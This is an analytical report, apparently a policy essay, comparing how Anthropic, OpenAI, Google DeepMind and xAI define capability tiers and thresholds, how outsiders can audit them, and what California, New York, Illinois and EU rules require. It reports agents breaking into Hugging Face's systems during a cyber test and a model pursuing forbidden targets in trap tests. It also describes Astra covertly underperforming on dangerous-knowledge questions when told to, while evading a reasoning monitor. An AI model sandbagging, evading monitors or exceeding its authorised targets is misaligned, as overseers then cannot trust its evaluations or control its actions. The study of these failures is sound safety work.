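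It would have changed some beliefs. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who could see only public models could reasonably conclude that there had been a single jump, at Mythos Preview, and that the trend had not changed. Even the jump could be interpreted in more than one way. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes its size, but also reports that Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI. The estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 only when data on unreleased models was included.

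It is harder to say whether it would have changed anyone's decision. By April, well before it considered the threshold met, Anthropic had launched the ambitious security projects that its policy plans for this threshold. The trustees who elect most of its board receive the full Risk Report and may demand an outside review, but Mowshowitz observes that they had not demanded one for the August report. Those with the power to act inside the company already had the detailed figures. The people who might have benefited from three months' notice were the legislators, other developers and outside researchers who lacked those figures, and no public evidence shows what they would have done with it.

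A published series would also have left the main disagreements unresolved. Its entries measure different things: how productive people feel, how fast research inputs are changing, and how steeply benchmark scores rise. August's 1.97 is a central estimate from a leading indicator and September's "at least 1.5" is a lower bound, so the drop does not mean that progress slowed. A reader would still have had to choose a baseline, decide whether 1.4 or 1.9 was the better answer, and guess how much of the increase was due to AI. The pace of research is also only indirectly related to the harm. In the same week, METR judged that the pace was near the threshold and that the risk of catastrophe was low.

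Such a series may also become harder to continue. The automated tests had stopped being useful by Opus 4.5, and METR's hardest software tasks could no longer bound Mythos 5's abilities. In late November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure even as they improved. A company can still issue a yes-or-no verdict when its tests fail, as Anthropic did in February by relying on the opinions of 16 employees. If Anthropic had been required to publish a number with an honest range, the range would have widened, and readers would have seen that the evidence was getting worse.

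## How have OpenAI and Google DeepMind handled models near a tier boundary?

OpenAI once published a rough version of the running scale that Anthropic's record lacks. Its original Preparedness Framework, released in December 2023, rated each kind of risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI planned to report these ratings before and after applying mitigations. Readers could therefore see a model move from Low to Medium long before it came near a level that restricted its release.

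### From four levels to two

In April 2025, OpenAI cut the scale to High and Critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes these as "two clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments". A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at Critical could open unprecedented ones.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on LessWrong, accepts much of OpenAI's case that the Low and Medium levels had no practical role. Every OpenAI model would be at least Low, any decent model was by then at least Medium, and people agreed that OpenAI could release Medium models. But the post defends the two levels because they gave readers a scale from 0 to 4 for comparing models. Removing them was a loss for outsiders, though probably a small one if nearly every new model was going to be Medium.

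The same revision removed more information by ending OpenAI's practice of rating risk before and after mitigation. OpenAI now assigns a tier for capability alone and judges the safeguards in a separate report. The old post-mitigation rating was not very informative, however. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI meant to obtain it by repeating the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, and that a model that refuses a plain request may still comply when jailbroken.

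OpenAI also stopped rating persuasion under the framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a new group of "research categories" that have no tiers. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) lists other research categories, such as a model's ability to conceal its capabilities or prevent its own shutdown.

### Treated as High

OpenAI has only two thresholds, so how it treats a model when the evidence for High is incomplete matters a lot. It has usually acted as if the model had reached High. In June 2025, when its models were approaching High for biology, it announced stronger safeguards. In December, Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk. OpenAI dates "the first model we treated as High capability in cybersecurity" to February 2026. The 2025 framework supports this approach by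 committing staff to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, and the model's biology results show how thin the evidence for a tier can be. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of laboratory skill, each with an indicative threshold based on how well human experts did.

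| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes because a model that refuses may have known the answer. On the tacit knowledge test, this choice alone puts Astra over the threshold. Its true score is between 63%, if it could have answered none of the questions it refused, and 90%, if it could have answered all of them.

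By this count, Astra passed three of the four tests. But OpenAI thinks the tests on tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols may be saturated, meaning that recent models score too high on them for the results to be informative, and it is considering retiring both. Without them, Astra would be above the threshold on one test and below it on the other. OpenAI concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" and added that wet lab studies might change this.

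The precaution is sensible. OpenAI already had the High safeguards for biology in place, and keeping them on a model that didn't need them would do little harm compared with leaving them off one that did. The label works less well as information. Elsewhere in the same system card, OpenAI wrote that Astra reaches the High level in biology, without the qualification, and a reader who sees only the tier cannot recover it.

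Better tests would not remove all doubt, because the High threshold is vague. It refers to a model that enables "novices" to create known threats. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that this could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a wet lab study found that a model enabled one in twenty novices to complete the whole process, OpenAI would still have to decide whether the model met the threshold.

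### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI first had to deal with its top capability tier during another emergency. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. In response, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks.

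On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It said it was pausing internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules, monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and arranging for government agencies to test it. By 18 August, the two-week pause was over but the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the work it covered.

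The same statement called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". In May, OpenAI (2026) had still described that framework as the foundation of how it managed the most serious risks. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) linked the rewrite to both the breach and Astra nearing the Critical threshold.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September.

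By the time OpenAI called Astra Critical, it considered the safeguards ready, so its rule about halting development had no effect. Earlier, while the finding was still "cannot rule out", OpenAI had stopped work that didn't meet its new security rules and let the rest continue. This in effect created a stage between High and Critical that its policy did not contain.

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. It did not do so, assigned Astra's tier using the 2025 definitions, and does not appear to have published a revised framework by early December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, organises the company's safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release.

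### How strong was the evidence?

One of the two routes to Critical requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.

OpenAI's most direct evidence came from long trials in which its experts watched Astra work but could not offer it any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate trial, it took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

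Scores on standard tests also rose sharply. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed at High. Irregular, an AI security company, ran the last three tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) | Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering, best of four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking out of software like OpenAI's own internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
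| Attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| The seven hardest "Elite" challenges | 0 | 0 |

Astra also got full marks on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected this score was too high. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one from its training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 recently published flaws. Astra did much better than Sol on these too, and found two previously unknown flaws.

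However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, though it saw Astra find unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, some of them severe. Whether all this amounts to "many hardened" systems depends on what "many" and "hardened" mean, and OpenAI has not quantified either. The Critical rating for cyber therefore looks like a reasonable judgment on mixed evidence. It was probably also right to act on that rating, because waiting for Astra to defeat every hardened target would have meant acting too late.

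### How much did High cover?

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cyber, and Astra reached Critical about six months later. OpenAI strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch in between, even though those models were all labeled High. In August it also began to require its new monitoring for all training and testing in which models "of Sol capability or higher" use tools. This created a new threshold inside the High tier, which OpenAI defined by a particular model because the framework had no name for it.

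The tests OpenAI had used to identify High models would soon have stopped showing these differences. By September, OpenAI had retired two of the tests, including its capture-the-flag exercises, because the newest models got near the maximum score.

The Hugging Face breach is a reason not to read the tiers as a ranking of danger. It happened before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. Safeguards were part of the problem, because OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or test that used tools. When OpenAI later set traps modelled on the incident, Sol, rated High, went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra, rated Critical, never did. Astra behaved better on this measure, though it could have done more damage if it had misbehaved.

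In biology, the difference between the models under the same label was much smaller. Astra and Sol got similar scores on several tests run by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and Sol was ahead on one. Astra did better than Sol when working on its own. When asked to reproduce biological AI models from published papers, a version of Astra without refusals reached 83% of the original performance, compared with 69% for Sol.

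OpenAI's system card also indicates roughly how far Astra is from Critical in biology. On three tests of biological prediction with thresholds of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.75, Sol had scored 0.53, 0.30 and 0.43. Astra scored 0.53, 0.40 and 0.45. This suggests that biological capability moved slowly towards Critical while cyber capability jumped, which helps anyone deciding where to prepare first. However, the thresholds are provisional. OpenAI set them partly by asking 14 outside experts and says setting them was difficult.

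Astra is below High for AI research, but how far below is less clear. It fixed 78% of a set of real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to solve. OpenAI describes this as below its indicative threshold but doesn't give the threshold in its discussion of the result, so a reader can't tell whether Astra missed it by one point or by fifteen.

Any finding that a model is below a threshold also assumes that the model performed as well as it could. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid being caught, a monitor that read Astra's written reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had failed on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

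Astra did this when instructed to, and in other tests OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to break safety rules. Even so, a deliberate drop of 16 points would be large enough to matter, since Astra missed the threshold for High by about 9 points on the test of published lab protocols. The uncertainty range around such a score would have to be wider for Astra than it was for Sol, but the tier cannot show this.

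### Google DeepMind's buffer

Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model is approaching a critical level. These test the model on the threat scenarios behind each level and estimate how close it is. The gap between a critical level and the alert threshold below it is called the safety buffer.

Google needs a buffer because it does not fully assess every version of a model. It does a full assessment before the first public release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. The buffer therefore has to be at least as wide as the improvement a model can make between assessments.

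Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critical level corresponds to a score of 80 on some test, that models gain 3 points a month, and that full assessments are six months apart. The alert threshold should then be no higher than 62. If progress speeds up to 5 points a month, the threshold should be no higher than 50. Google allows staff to adjust the alert thresholds or test more often when progress is too fast for the existing buffer. To do this, staff need graded estimates of the score and its rate of change, even though the alert itself is yes-or-no.

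*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI's lack of a buffer for a different reason. Tests show only the least a model can do, so the post recommends adding a conservative allowance for any ability that better testing would reveal. If tests in the invented example understated ability by 8 points, the alert threshold would have to drop from 62 to 54.

Google is less worried about this when it assesses AI research capabilities. Outsiders may try harder than Google does to get a weapon design or a cyberattack out of a model, but Google doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research. It may therefore use its own rate of progress as evidence in that domain, although such evidence arrives late, as Anthropic also found.

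### Tracked levels and the models below them

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of its critical levels to pick out the threats that needed the strictest governance. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant but not severe risks. The sharper definitions may well have left some worrying models below the critical levels, and the Tracked levels bring some of them back under review. When a model reaches a Tracked level, staff must assess the residual risk before release but don't have to write a safety case.

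Cybersecurity has no Tracked level, so the alert threshold is the only marker below the critical level there.

Under Google's policy, a model that reaches no critical level is "deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk". Google reasons that it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. This follows almost by definition, because Google defines each critical level as the smallest set of abilities that opens a path to severe harm. But it holds only if Google's staff have identified every important path and tested for it properly.

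Google's critical levels for weapons and cyberattacks refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on how many people might attack and how often they would succeed, so staff need at least a rough estimate of risk to apply these definitions. The rule is therefore also a smaller step from capability to risk than it first appears.

But the rule can treat models with similar risks very differently. Suppose the cyber level corresponded to $1 billion a year in expected damage (Google gives no figure). A model that added $1.1 billion would need a safety case and a review of its residual risk. A model that added $900 million would count as acceptable, and Google would not have to consider how widely it planned to release the model or how often people had misused similar ones. Google also judges one model at a time, so two models that each added $900 million would both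 pass, although together they would add more expected damage than the $1.1 billion model.

Google's policy makes this cutoff less sharp in two ways. Google applies some safeguards to all its models, so even one rated "acceptable" has some protection. A model just below the cyber level should also have triggered the alert, which requires staff to analyse the risk and draw up a response. The rule is weakest for a model that has moved close to the critical level without triggering the alert, either because the tests missed something or because the buffer was too narrow.

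OpenAI's policy has a less strict version of the same rule. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for more evidence even when a model stays below the indicative thresholds.

### Precaution or a buffer

When OpenAI is unsure which tier a model belongs in, it moves the model up a tier, while Google adds a warning below the tier. The comparison is uneven because there is a public record of OpenAI using its approach with Astra, but Google's framework describes only what the company intends to do.

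OpenAI's approach is safer when staff are under pressure to release a model, because the High safeguards apply once they treat it as High. After an alert, Google's staff may move the alert threshold, which may be correct but could also be an excuse for a company in a hurry. Google's approach preserves more information because it keeps "near the level" and "at the level" as separate findings, whereas OpenAI's High includes both models that have the ability and models that only might.

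Precaution also becomes more burdensome at higher tiers. By 2026, treating a model as High for biology was little extra burden for OpenAI. Treating one as possibly Critical for cyber meant delayed training, isolated computers and heavy monitoring. These measures give a company a reason to put off saying it "cannot rule out" Critical capability for as long as it can. OpenAI said so in August, the day after reaching that conclusion, but a rule that depends on this candour could easily fail if a company were less forthcoming.

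A buffer below Critical would have helped OpenAI most before August. Over the following weeks, it had to define security requirements, move its research to safer systems and extend its monitoring while a model that might be Critical already existed. An alert threshold that an earlier model such as Sol could have triggered would have given the company a reason to start this work sooner. OpenAI's framework already called for extreme caution with models "forecasted to reach Critical", so the company could have started anyway, but it had no set point at which a forecast required action.

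## Are tiers easier for outsiders to check than graded estimates?

OpenAI and Google both rely on their own staff to acknowledge when a model is near a boundary. Outsiders who don't want to take the staff's word for it need claims they can check, and a tier looks easier to check than a probability.

Suppose a developer promises to run weapons filters on every model in its High tier. An auditor can look in the company's records to see whether the tests put a model in that tier and whether the filters were running. Suppose instead that the developer promises to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 1,000. If the real chance is 1 in 50, there is still an 82% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe, compared with 99% if the real chance is 1 in 1,000. The auditor would therefore learn almost nothing from ten years without a catastrophe. She would learn a lot if one happened,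 but too late to prevent it.

A probability is also easy to adjust. An analyst who lowers the chance of success at each of an attacker's five stages by a tenth lowers the overall probability by 41%, enough to turn 1 in 700 into less than 1 in 1,000. An auditor who objects would have to show that one of those small changes was unreasonable, which is hard when nobody has good data on any stage. A developer that leaves the filters off a model rated High can't defend that decision as a small change to an uncertain estimate.

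### Why only coarse claims may be believable

An argument from economics suggests that outsiders may have to settle for coarse claims anyway, because they have no reason to believe finer ones. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act without knowing it. The sender and receiver want somewhat different actions, and the sender can say anything without penalty. Crawford and Sobel proved that once each side has adapted to the other, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges contains the truth.

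Suppose a model's risk could be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The developer knows the value, but the regulator has to estimate it and sets the strictness of the safeguards to match its best estimate. The developer wants safeguards 10 points looser than the true risk calls for. If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer whose model stood at 80 would report 70. If the regulator expected this and added 10 to every report, the developer would report 60 instead, and the regulator would soon be unable to learn anything about the risk from the figures.

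A two-tier system can keep reports honest if the boundary is at 70, because no developer then gains by lying. The regulator responds to "low" with a strictness of 35 and to "high" with 85, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer at 80 wants a strictness of 70, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it reports "high". A developer at 60 wants 50, which is closer to 35, so it reports "low". A developer at exactly 70 wants 60, which is equally far from both responses.

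Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, shows that in cases like this each tier has to be wider than the next riskier one by four times the disagreement, which here means 40 points. Three tiers would need widths of more than 0, 40 and 80 points, which don't fit on a 100-point scale. If the developer wanted safeguards only 5 points looser, three tiers would fit, with widths of about 53, 33 and 13. If it wanted them 25 points looser, the regulator could not learn anything from its reports. The widest tier always covers the lowest risks, so reports of low risk have to be vague. The regulator can believe fairly precise reports of high risk, because a developer that wants loose safeguards has no reason to invent them.

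This explains why a regulator might be able to believe only coarse claims, but it doesn't make such claims desirable. In the two-tier example, the regulator's average squared error is 308, and it would fall to zero if the developer could prove its exact figure. The developer would also benefit, because the average squared gap between the safeguards it wants and the ones it gets would fall from 408 to 100.

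Whether developers report honestly also depends on where the policy puts the boundary. If the boundary were at 50 and the regulator responded with 25 or 75, a developer with a model between 50 and 60 would do better by reporting "low". In this example, two tiers produce honest reports only when the boundary is at 70, and nobody knows where the equivalent point is for a real company.

A real developer differs from this sender mainly because it can show its evidence. In 1981, Grossman and Milgrom each analysed a sender like this, who can withhold information but can't lie. The developer with the safest model shows its results, which makes regulators think worse of everyone who stays silent. The developer with the next safest model then shows its results too, and this continues until nearly everyone has. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from lying without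 penalty to being unable to lie. Developers probably fall somewhere in between, because outsiders can repeat some tests on a released model, and a company that makes a false statement can be fined or lose staff or customers.

However, an omission is only suspicious if the developer has no good reason for it. Anthropic doesn't want to help its competitors, which is a plausible reason for redacting much of what METR saw, so readers can't infer bad news from an omission.

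Regulators can also ask more than one source. Wolitzky describes conditions under which a receiver can learn the whole truth from two senders by responding to any disagreement with an action that both dislike. Outside evaluators could be a second source if they saw the same evidence and did not depend on the developer. Unverifiable claims can also carry more detail when they are comparisons. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller who only wants to make a sale can still say honestly which of two goods is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A developer that wants to look safe overall may likewise have no reason to lie about whether biology or cybersecurity worries it more.

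The example also assumes that the developer knows its model's risk exactly, cares only about getting looser safeguards, and leaves the decision to the regulator. Real developers are unsure of the risk, also want investors to think their models are powerful, and choose most safeguards themselves.

### Numerical cutoffs and verbal thresholds

xAI (2025), the company behind the Grok models, set two numerical limits in its framework of December 2025. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK. MASK is a public benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

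xAI set its limit for loss of control as a score on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model lies. Anyone with access to a Grok model can run MASK and compare the result with the limit, but a pass shows little about danger. A model that lied in 49% of the tests would pass, and *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post about an earlier version of the framework with the same limits, objects that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment".

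The limit on restricted queries is closer to the harm but harder for outsiders to check, because xAI used an internal set of questions. The rule also did not specify how many questions the test had to contain. A model that answered 8% of such queries overall would have about a 23% chance of passing a test with 50 questions, and almost no chance of passing one with 1,000.

A clear limit still needs someone to enforce it. xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that apparently exceeded the MASK limit. The company said the results did not pose serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The post points out that the rule had no exception for coding models. The numerical limit did not stop the release, but it let the blogger see that xAI had departed from the rule.

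Neither limit appears in the framework that xAI (2026) adopted in June. The company now reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but does not describe those tiers, and makes an "overall judgment based on all the available evidence". It also promises to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but does not name a level that it would refuse to accept. Outsiders can therefore no longer compare a model with xAI's tiers.

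Verbal thresholds are closer to what people worry about but harder to check. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, for example, is met if a model can significantly help people who have basic technical training. To check this, an auditor needs both trials with human participants and agreement among experts on how much help is significant.

| Threshold | What an auditor needs | What the answer leaves open |
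|---|---|---|
| xAI, until June 2026: dishonest in under half of MASK tests | The benchmark and access to the model | Nearly everything about loss of control |
| xAI, until June 2026: answers under 1 in 20 restricted queries | The private questions and the model's answers | Whether attackers would succeed with other prompts |
| Anthropic: significantly helps people with basic training make known weapons | Human trials and expert judgment | How well the safeguards would stop them |
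| Anthropic: AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Internal records covering several generations of models | Whether faster progress leads to catastrophe |

Anthropic's doubling threshold is also numerical, but outsiders need far more access to check it than to run MASK. They can easily check a number only if they can measure the same thing in the same way.

### An assessment of twelve frameworks

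*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) examines what twelve companies have committed to. It scores each company on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. One criterion is whether the company has described the largest risk it is willing to accept in each domain. The scoring scale is itself coarse, with seven steps from 0 to 100%, but the researchers published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so a reader who doubts a score can look up the reasoning.

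Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. The researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write G42's framework. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds, and most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what would count as meaningful. No company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. According to the assessment, no company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse either, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. This seems inconsistent with xAI's limit of 1 in 20, which was such a standard, though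 a loose one.

Companies with fewer levels did not score better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which used several tiers, each scored 50% for describing their capability thresholds in words, while Google DeepMind, which mostly used a single critical level, scored 25%. This is weak evidence, because the researchers treated gradation as a merit in itself. Google DeepMind's change to one threshold is more informative. Version 2.0 of its framework described a model that sped up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 kept the level but replaced the comparison with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which gives an auditor no number to compare a measured pace with.

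Stelling and colleagues distinguish two purposes for a framework. Companies can use it to develop their own methods, where flexible wording helps, or outsiders can use it to hold companies to account. The researchers conclude that current frameworks suit the first purpose better, because companies so often write that they "may consider" a step or will act "as appropriate".

The scores measure companies' written policies rather than their conduct. A company could score well for a clearly defined threshold that it had set far too high. The researchers also assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. Outsiders can still check some promises without special access. For example, xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, and anybody could see that the document was missing.

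### What the law requires

Lawmakers have started to build on these frameworks, which GovAI describes as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. Stelling and colleagues summarise the Californian and European rules. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) covers New York, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

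| Rules | What large developers must disclose | How authorities or auditors check |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A public framework that also covers internal use; incident reports within 15 days | Fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A public framework; reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
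| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar duties to California's and New York's | Independent audits every year from 2028 |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | A framework that meets set criteria, which goes to the EU's AI Office | The AI Office reviews it |

California can punish a company for breaking promises it wrote itself, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Enforcing self-written promises could reward vague wording. A developer that promises a jailbreak rate below 1% breaks that promise if the rate is 2%, but it may never clearly break a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. Illinois audits will have the same problem if they check each company only against its own framework.

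### Checking the procedure and checking the answer

Among the three main developers, Anthropic has the most detailed published rules for outside review. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company commissions a review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedural commitments. The reviewer looks at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". For example, a Risk Report must describe the company as it was no more than 30 days before publication. The August report described the company as of 15 July and came out exactly 30 days later, on 14 August, so it met the requirement. A reviewer can check this without judging whether the risk was really "low".

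Anthropic has separate rules for reviews of substance. Reviewers receive the Risk Report with only the cuts that the law or the company's legal rights require. They assess whether the report contains enough information and sound reasoning, and identify any disagreements with its main claims. They also judge whether the cuts in the public version are justified and whether any are relevant to those disagreements. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days.

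A reviewing organisation must have no financial stake in Anthropic and should not depend on the company for survival. Individual reviewers must have no close personal relationships with the company's staff. Since April, Anthropic's trustees have also had to approve the choice of reviewers.

Unless the trustees request a full review, Anthropic has to arrange one only if it has concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automated research and has cut important information from the public report. Outsiders' right to see the evidence therefore depends on the company's verdict about the tier. In August, that verdict was "not yet", so the policy did not require a review of it, even though this was the judgment that most needed a second opinion.

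METR reviewed the August report anyway. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, though it cut nothing. The terms changed within weeks. For the November review of automated research, METR had much wider access, and Anthropic could cut only non-public information. METR could also disclose whether its findings relied heavily on the cut material, so a reader can discount a conclusion that rests on hidden evidence.

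All twelve companies in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside reviewers' findings. Anthropic's current policy comes closer to such a promise. It forbids reviewers to disclose confidential information but otherwise lets them publish what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them.

### Coarse claims about risk

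A High capability rating and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe differ in subject as well as precision. The rating describes what a model can do, while the probability describes how likely a disaster is, and this difference in subject is what makes the probability hard to check. Anthropic's verdict that a risk is "low" is as coarse as any capability tier, yet an auditor would find it even harder to refute than 1 in 1,000, because the company could always reply that she had misunderstood the word. A test score is a fine-grained claim about ability, and an auditor with the test and the model can check it by rerunning the test.

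One advantage of coarse claims is that an auditor can confirm them with rougher measurements. Suppose a company's true pace of AI progress is 1.2 times the old one, and outsiders can measure that multiple to within 0.3. They can confirm that it is below 2, but they can't tell 1.2 from 1.4. This advantage disappears near the threshold, where the verdict is most in doubt. At 1.97, they can confirm neither the figure nor the tier, and METR could not settle the question even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

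Outsiders' ability to check a policy therefore depends mainly on defined measurements and access to evidence, not on having few levels. When xAI dropped its numbers but kept its tiers, outsiders could no longer check the tiers. An auditor with enough evidence to verify "less than two" has usually seen the estimate behind it, so publishing the estimate and the method would give her more to check. She would still need a stated threshold to know when the company has to act, but the company can set one on a graded scale.

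## Do tiers make safety commitments clearer and harder to abandon?

Stating a threshold in advance could change what a company does even if outsiders never check it. A developer that assesses each release from scratch has just paid for a long training run, and its competitors are close behind. It can also read most of the evidence about risk in more than one way, so it will be tempted to find the risk acceptable. A company that has already promised specific safeguards for a given capability has less room to rationalize a release without them.

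*Rules Rather than Discretion*, a 1977 paper by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, gives a general form of this argument. It shows that a government that picks the best action at every moment can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule, even if its goals never change. In one example, the government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once people have built them, its best choice is to pay for dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build. If the government could bind itself never to protect such houses, people would build elsewhere. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

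An AI company can get into the same position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company loses 3 units by building safeguards early, 20 by holding back a finished model until they are ready, and 12 in expected harm by releasing it without them. If the model is finished and the safeguards are not, the company loses less by releasing it. Staff who foresee this will work on something else, because neglecting the safeguards will never hold up a release, and the company will lose 12. If they believe the company would delay the model, they will build the safeguards on time, and the company will lose only 3 without having to delay anything.

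Staff will believe the threat only if breaking the promise would make the company lose more than 8 further units, so that release would be worse for it than delay. Until recently no law enforced these promises, so that loss had to come from embarrassment and reduced trust. A sharp threshold can increase the loss by making a breach easy to see.

Specifying commitments in advance also takes work. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed when that work is worthwhile. A rule fixes the details before anyone acts, like a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard, like "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves them for a judge to work out afterwards. Rules take more effort to write but less to follow and apply, so they suit cases that are similar and come up often. Standards suit cases that are rare and varied. Decisions about frontier models are rare and varied,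 which favours standards, but the company usually acts as its own judge.

Kaplow also warned against confusing rules with simplicity. An income tax schedule is a rule, though it can set a different tax for every income, while "acceptable risk" is a standard with only two possible results. The commitment argument therefore supports deciding in advance, but it supports coarse tiers only if people find them easier to agree on, remember or enforce than a graded rule.

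### If-then commitments

METR argued for responsible scaling policies in September 2023. It wanted each developer to state which capabilities it could handle with its current protections, and when it would stop scaling up until those protections improved. METR hoped that people who disagreed about the danger could accept the same policy. Those who thought dangerous models were far off would give up little, because the conditions for stopping would not arise soon, while those who expected such models shortly would get a halt when they arrived.

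Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, generalized it a year later in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay the model if the safeguards need more time. He hoped such promises would make companies work urgently on safeguards, give lawmakers practices to copy, and help people agree on how large the risks were. He says getting one company to pause alone was never a core goal.

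METR's proposal also allowed an exception. A developer could keep scaling if its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. It also had to admit openly that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic included a narrow version in its first policy, for an "extreme emergency". According to GovAI, Anthropic's second policy widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, so people who read only the main text would not have seen that the promise to pause depended on competitors.

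### What the thresholds made Anthropic build

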